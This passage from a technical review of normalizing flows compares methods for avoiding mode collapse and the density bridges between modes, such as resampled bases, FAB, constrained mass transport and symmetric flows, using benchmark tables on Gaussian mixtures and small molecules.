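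Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows*, let a neural network shape the base instead. The model draws a noise point $z$ from a standard Gaussian $\pi$ and keeps it with probability $a(z)$, which the network computes. Otherwise it draws again. The density of the points it keeps is

$$p_0(z) = \frac{\pi(z)\,a(z)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \pi(z)\,a(z)\,dz .$$

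To limit the waiting time, the model keeps the hundredth point regardless of the network's output, which adds a small share of the plain Gaussian to the distribution it samples from. The network and the flow train together, and nobody has to specify the number of modes.

For the running example, a suitable acceptance function and a linear map with a slope of 4.12 reproduce the target almost exactly. This avoids a steep map, but the model keeps only about 29% of its proposals, so it needs an average of 3.4 draws per sample.

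Under maximum likelihood, replacing a flow's Gaussian base with a mixture or resampled base reduces the bridges between modes. Schölkopf and colleagues trained 16-layer RealNVP flows on a circle of eight Gaussians. With a Gaussian base, thin filaments of density joined the modes, and the KL divergence from the target was 0.090. A mixture of ten Gaussians as the base lowered it to 0.060 and the resampled base to 0.043, with no visible filaments. The resampled base also fitted two concentric rings, which the mixture base could not represent properly.

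The results under reverse KL are less clear. On the same eight Gaussians, the divergence fell from 0.167 with the Gaussian base to 0.122 with the resampled base. A model that leaves one of eight equal modes empty has a reverse KL of at least $\ln(8/7) = 0.134$, so the flow with the resampled base kept all eight. The flow with the Gaussian base may or may not have lost one.

A harder test used alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms. Two angles in its backbone distinguish its stable shapes, and a Ramachandran plot shows the joint distribution of these angles. The table gives the KL divergence between the distribution from a long simulation and the distribution from each RealNVP flow.

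| Base | Layers | Maximum likelihood | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 16 | 4.79 | 7.63 |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 16 | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Resampled | 16 | 3.00 | 6.92 |
| Gaussian | 19 | 2.26 | not reported |

Switching the resampled flow from reverse KL to maximum likelihood helped far more than adding the resampled base to the flow trained with reverse KL. Even under maximum likelihood, adding three ordinary layers gave a better Ramachandran plot than using the resampled base, although the resampled base fitted the 60 individual coordinates better on average. The mixture base was unstable in training, and its scores varied widely between runs.

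In the maximum-likelihood experiment, resampling made training 49% slower and sampling four times slower. The likelihood is also no longer exact, because $Z$ can only be estimated. Importance sampling still works, since $Z$ cancels when the weights are normalised. Estimating $Z$ in high dimensions takes too many samples, so Schölkopf and colleagues split the base distribution into groups of fewer than 100 coordinates. On CIFAR-10 images, resampling improved a Glow flow with 16 layers per level only slightly, from 3.339 to 3.332 bits per dimension.

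### A choice between several maps

A mixture of flows picks one of several invertible maps at random for each sample. In the running example, the maps $z-4$ and $z+4$, each with probability ½, reproduce the target exactly with a slope of 1. Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2022), in *Discretely Indexed Flows*, generalise this by letting the probability $w_k$ of each map depend on the noise point. The density remains an exact finite sum,

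$$q(x) = \sum_k w_k(z_k)\,p_0(z_k)\,\big|\det J_{g_k^{-1}}(x)\big|, \qquad z_k = g_k^{-1}(x).$$

The drawback is that a deep model has many routes to sum over. Cornish and colleagues point out that with $I$ choices in each of $L$ layers the sum has $I^L$ terms, so ten layers with two choices each need 1,024. The RAD model of Dinh and colleagues avoids the sum by dividing the data space into regions so that only one route leads to each point. But its density jumps at the borders between regions, which makes training hard, and Dinh and colleagues reported results only for simple two-dimensional targets.

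A choice of maps does not protect against mode collapse under reverse KL either. The Gaussian mixtures of Soletskyi and colleagues could match their target exactly without any steep map, but they still lost modes.

Cornish and colleagues use a continuous index instead. Each layer draws a vector $u$ from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on $z$, and then computes

$$x = f\big(e^{-s(u)} \odot z - t(u)\big),$$

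where $f$ is an ordinary invertible layer, $s$ and $t$ are neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If $f$ alone would send a noise point into a gap, a suitable $u$ can redirect it to a mode.

In this practical form, the output is still a continuous function of Gaussian noise ($z$ and the noise used to generate $u$), so the steepness bound for separate modes applies to the whole model. The networks that choose and use $u$ can now supply the steepness because, unlike a residual block, they have no fixed cap on it.

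The experiments fit this account. The table gives the average test log-likelihood in nats (higher is better) for five standard datasets. The indexed and plain spline flows have the same number of parameters.

| Dataset | Residual, 10 layers | Residual, 100 layers | Indexed residual, 10 layers | Spline | Indexed spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −2.73 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gas | 4.16 | 10.57 | 12.12 | 13.01 | 12.94 |
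| Hepmass | −20.68 | −16.67 | −13.74 | −14.30 | −13.83 |
| Miniboone | −14.2 | −11.16 | −8.10 | −10.68 | −9.93 |
| BSDS300 | 123.51 | 148.05 | 160.50 | 157.59 | 157.60 |

Ten residual layers with indexing beat a hundred without it on every dataset, using about a tenth of the parameters. Spline flows, which have no built-in cap on steepness, gained less than one nat from indexing on every dataset. Affine autoregressive flows also have no such cap, but they gained 2.8 nats on Gas, so indexing must help in some other way too. These datasets have no list of modes, and we cannot tell from a better likelihood whether a model recovered a missing mode.

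An indexed flow does not give an exact likelihood, so training maximises a lower bound and evaluation averages many random draws of $u$. Cornish and colleagues note that, for the same reason, it can't be used directly in variational inference, where the loss needs the exact density of each sample.

### Added noise, added dimensions, or no map

Stochastic normalizing flows insert random moves between the invertible layers. A typical move shifts a sample slightly and accepts or rejects the shift according to the density there. Such moves can carry samples out of the gaps between modes, which weakens bridges, but a small shift rarely reaches a distant mode. The model can no longer compute the density of its samples and provides only importance weights. Generating one sample also takes many evaluations of the energy.

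An existing stochastic flow trained by maximum likelihood reproduced the Ramachandran plot of alanine dipeptide well. Schölkopf and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.24 for it, against 3.00 for their own resampled flow. But the stochastic flow's average error on single coordinates was more than twenty times as large as the resampled flow's. They warn against reading much into the comparison, because the stochastic flow also had extra dimensions and fewer layers.

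An augmented flow adds noise coordinates to the data, transforms the larger space invertibly, and discards the extra coordinates from each output. The map from noise to data is then not invertible, so it can produce a ring without a gap. The extra coordinates don't help with separate modes, because the isoperimetric bound is the same in any number of dimensions and discarding coordinates doesn't move points farther apart. The exact likelihood is lost here too.

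Autoregressive Boltzmann generators drop the map altogether. (A Boltzmann generator is a model that samples the shapes of a physical system from its energy.) As Feng and colleagues describe them, these models write the density as

$$q(x) = \prod_j q(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

and model each factor directly, so the likelihood stays exact with no determinant to compute. If a factor is, say, a mixture of Gaussians, it can have two modes with an almost empty gap. Generation has to proceed one coordinate at a time. These models also learn by likelihood from molecular simulations, so they depend on the simulation having visited every mode.

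### A new divergence still needs new samples

One obvious change to training is to mix the forward and reverse KL divergences. In the earlier example, one Gaussian stays at 4 and another has to move from 4 to −4. Reverse KL has a barrier along this path, but a loss with a quarter forward KL and three quarters reverse KL falls the whole way, from 4.3 to 0. However, the forward term needs samples from the target. According to *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (Dern, Redl and colleagues, 2025), the original Boltzmann generators of 2019 learned mainly from the energy by reverse KL but still needed some target samples to cover the modes.

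The two KL divergences are limiting cases of a wider family, the α-divergences. *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap meets Differentiable Particle Physics*, a 2024 paper, gives the reverse KL as the limit α → 0 and the forward KL as α → 1. At α = 2 the divergence is proportional to

$$\int \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx ,$$

which equals 1 for a perfect model. In the running example it is about $10^{27}$ when the left mode is missing, 2.8 when the weights are 90/10, and infinite when a mode is half as wide as it should be. For the bridge holding 5% of the probability it is only 1.05. This divergence punishes missing modes even more than forward KL does and hardly notices bridges.

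Choosing it is not enough, because an estimate from the flow's own samples contains nothing from a missing mode. Midgley, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap*, therefore changed the samples as well. Their method, FAB, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of samples from the flow.
2. Move the samples towards the distribution proportional to $p^2/q$. They pass through one or more intermediate distributions, with a few random moves at each, and every sample accumulates an importance weight. This procedure is annealed importance sampling.
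3. Train the flow to raise its log density at the resulting points, in proportion to their weights.
4. Store the points in a buffer and reuse them for several updates, favouring those with high weights. As the flow changes, multiply each weight by the old flow density divided by the new one.

The distribution $p^2/q$ is high where the target has much probability and the flow has little. If the flow in the running example covers only the right-hand mode, $p^2/q$ is about $8\times10^{13}$ times as high at −4 as at 4. A single sample in the left mode therefore gets an enormous weight, and the flow moves towards it at once, but the random moves must first produce that sample.

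### Forty Gaussians from a bad start

Midgley and colleagues tested changes of both kinds on one target, a mixture of 40 Gaussians in the plane. They deliberately started each flow with its samples in a small region. Every model used a 15-layer RealNVP flow except CRAFT, which is a chain of flows with resampling between them. The last column gives the average error in estimating the mean of a test function after reweighting. By comparison, a thousand exact samples from the target give an error of 8.6%.

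| Model | Training | Modes covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | Maximum likelihood on target samples | All | 9.0% |
| Plain flow | FAB with buffer | All | 8.9% |
| Plain flow | FAB without buffer | All | 9.4% |
| Plain flow | Reverse KL | Few | 26.0% |
| Flow with resampled base | Reverse KL | Few | 68.3% |
| Stochastic flow | Reverse KL | Few | 64.6% |
| CRAFT | Its own KL loss | Few | 98.8% |
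| Plain flow | α = 2, estimated from the flow's own samples | Few | 99.5% |

The plain flow could represent all 40 modes, so training caused its collapse under reverse KL. Neither a more expressive base nor stochastic layers prevented the collapse. The last row shows that FAB's divergence failed alone and worked only with samples that had moved beyond those the flow produced. The collapsed models' errors are a poor basis for ranking them, because each model had only three runs and the errors of the resampled and stochastic flows varied by around 20 points.

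The bad start makes this a severe test of exploration but weaker evidence about ordinary starts. FAB itself collapsed on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions in the benchmark by Blessing and colleagues.

Midgley and colleagues trained a 12-layer spline flow to model alanine dipeptide without simulation data. FAB with a buffer had an effective sample size (ESS) of 93% and a Ramachandran divergence of 0.003. Training with reverse KL gave divergences of 3.17 for the plain flow, 3.00 with a resampled base and 8.71 for a stochastic flow. FAB also did better than maximum likelihood training on simulated samples, which had an ESS of 2.8% and fit a rare mode poorly. FAB used a hundredth as many energy evaluations as the simulation that produced those samples.

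FAB needs extra evaluations of the flow and the energy for every batch. If it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampler, the target must also be differentiable. The trained flow is still an ordinary one, with exact densities and fast sampling.

### Constrained mass transport

von Klitzing, Blessing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport*, guide the flow through a series of intermediate targets. A common series multiplies powers of the starting density and the target, $q_0^{1-\beta}p^{\beta}$, and raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1. This can go wrong when the start is badly placed. If $q_0$ is the right-hand Gaussian of the running example, the left mode holds only 0.6% of the probability at $\beta = 0.8$ and 5% at $\beta = 0.9$, and then has to reach 50% at the very end. Von Klitzing and colleagues call such late jumps mass teleportation.

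Their method chooses each new target $q_{i+1}$ as the distribution with the lowest reverse KL that satisfies two limits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, q_i) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad H(q_i) - H(q) \le \varepsilon_2 ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The KL limit makes neighbouring targets overlap. The entropy limit stops the distribution from narrowing too fast. Losing one of two equal, separate modes lowers the entropy by $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so a small $\varepsilon_2$ rules out doing it in one step. The solution has a simple form,

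$$q_{i+1} \;\propto\; q_i^{\lambda/(1+\lambda+\eta)}\; p^{\,1/(1+\lambda+\eta)} ,$$

and the algorithm finds the two numbers $\lambda$ and $\eta$ from samples it already has. It then fits the flow to $q_{i+1}$ by forward KL, using reweighted samples from the previous flow.

Von Klitzing and colleagues compared methods on four molecules, using the same spline architecture for each. The table shows the smallest molecule and the two largest. "Excess" is a method's forward KL minus that of constrained mass transport, in nats. The last column gives the total variation distance between Ramachandran plots. TA-BG gradually lowers the temperature.

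| Molecule | Training | Excess | ESS | Ramachandran distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide, 60 dimensions | Reverse KL | 0.04 | 94% | 0.014 |
| | FAB | 0.02 | 95% | 0.010 |
| | Constrained transport | 0 | 98% | 0.009 |
| Alanine hexapeptide, 180 dimensions | Reverse KL | 4.25 | 22% | 0.077 |
| | FAB | 0.53 | 15% | 0.064 |
| | TA-BG | 0.08 | 18% | 0.026 |
| | Constrained transport | 0 | 30% | 0.025 |
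| ELIL tetrapeptide, 219 dimensions | Reverse KL | 15.49 | 1% | 0.261 |
| | FAB | 1.16 | 7% | 0.075 |
| | TA-BG | 0.43 | 14% | 0.025 |
| | Constrained transport | 0 | 26% | 0.031 |

Since every method used the same architecture, the large gaps under reverse KL come from training. On the largest molecule, TA-BG had the better Ramachandran plot, although only two of its runs succeeded. Maximum likelihood on simulated samples gave better plots than any of these methods on both large molecules (0.019 and 0.016), but required five to ten times as many energy evaluations as constrained transport.

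Reverse KL nearly matched the best method on alanine dipeptide here, but it lost modes of the same molecule in the earlier experiments of Midgley and colleagues. Both groups used this loss with spline flows and about 250 million evaluations, so some other detail of the setup must determine whether it loses modes on this molecule.

Von Klitzing and colleagues also tested the hexapeptide with one or both limits removed. With neither limit, the method reduces to forward KL on reweighted flow samples, and the flow collapsed. It also collapsed with only the KL limit. With only the entropy limit, training was unstable, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the flow lost a mode. With both limits, the flow kept its modes. The main drawback is computing time, because the flow needs many gradient updates for every intermediate target.

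### Energy-weighted flow matching

Flow matching normally needs data. Dern and colleagues replace the data with samples $x_1$ from any available distribution $r$ and weight each by $w(x_1) = e^{-U(x_1)}/r(x_1)$. For the straight paths described earlier, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{w(x_1)}{\mathbb E[w]}\,\big\|v_t(x_t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2\right].$$

This equals the ordinary flow-matching loss on the target in expectation if $r$ covers the whole target. The iterative version uses the current model as $r$ and refreshes it during training. Another version starts at a high temperature. Both still depend on the model reaching every mode.

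On 40 Gaussians in the plane, the simplest version, with a fixed $r$, produced samples from all the modes and reached a Wasserstein distance of 3.9, compared with 12.0 for FAB. On a cluster of 13 atoms, this version failed to converge, while the iterative version came close to FAB's performance. On a cluster of 55 atoms, the iterative version had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 98, compared with 126 for iDEM, a diffusion-based method, and 200 for FAB.

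The weak result is on a four-particle system, where the scores were 7.7 to 7.8, against 7.2 for both rivals. The iterative model also gave the peaks the wrong relative weights. Dern and colleagues suspect a bias from using the model as its own source of samples, but they have not confirmed it.

The method needed 10 million energy evaluations on the 13-atom cluster, 5,000 times fewer than iDEM. However, most of the training time went to computing the density of the continuous flow, which is slow. The comparison with FAB is also weak evidence about the causes of collapse, because both the model and the loss changed.

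### Symmetry

Many physical targets have modes that are copies of one another. If the atoms in a cluster of 13 identical atoms are labelled, each shape of the cluster appears $13! \approx 6.2$ billion times, once for each labelling. A flow that respects this symmetry gives every copy the same density, so it cannot lose one and keep another. Midgley and colleagues add that symmetries often reduce the number of dimensions. They cite a 2022 study in which Wirnsberger and colleagues built such physical knowledge into the base and layers of their flows, then trained them by reverse KL on solids with up to 512 atoms.

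For a target with mirror symmetry, like the running example, requiring $g(-z) = -g(z)$ gives the two modes equal weights. But the condition also forces $g(0) = 0$, so the centre of the Gaussian maps to the middle of the gap, and an exact match still needs a slope of 2,981. The missing mode returns, as it did on the smaller lattice of Nicoli and colleagues, even though the map is no less constrained than before.

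Kelly and colleagues describe a layer that also avoids the bridge. The flow generates only the absolute value of $x$, and the layer picks a random sign. In the running example, the flow has only one mode to learn, and its slope can stay near 1. The density can still be computed exactly, as half the flow's density at $|x|$. The overall map is no longer invertible, because each absolute value has two possible outputs.

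Symmetry helps only with modes that are exact copies of each other under that symmetry. If a small tilt in the energy makes their weights unequal, a flow that enforces equal weights will be wrong. Molecules such as alanine dipeptide have stable shapes that no symmetry connects, so training still has to find each one.

### What a new map and new training can each repair

When the reverse KL is left unchanged, new maps have restored missing modes only when they also added information about where the modes are. The two-mode base of Soletskyi and colleagues, the change of coordinates by Tam and colleagues, and the symmetric flows all did this, so their success does not prove that steepness was the obstacle. Flows with learned bases or stochastic layers, which add no such information, still missed most of the 40 Gaussians.

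Changing only how a flow is trained has recovered missing modes, both on the 40 Gaussians and on molecules, but it has not removed the bridges between modes. In experiments by Schölkopf and colleagues, maximum likelihood kept all eight Gaussians but left filaments between them, and changing the base distribution removed these. There is little reason to expect FAB's divergence to remove bridges any better than maximum likelihood does. The KLXX loss of Feng and colleagues comes closest, but they report only that it reduces visible leakage.

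A user who needs both full coverage and clean gaps between modes would have to combine the two kinds of change. Midgley and colleagues propose training CRAFT with FAB's divergence, but they warn that the combined method, like CRAFT, would not provide exact likelihoods and would need many energy evaluations for every sample.
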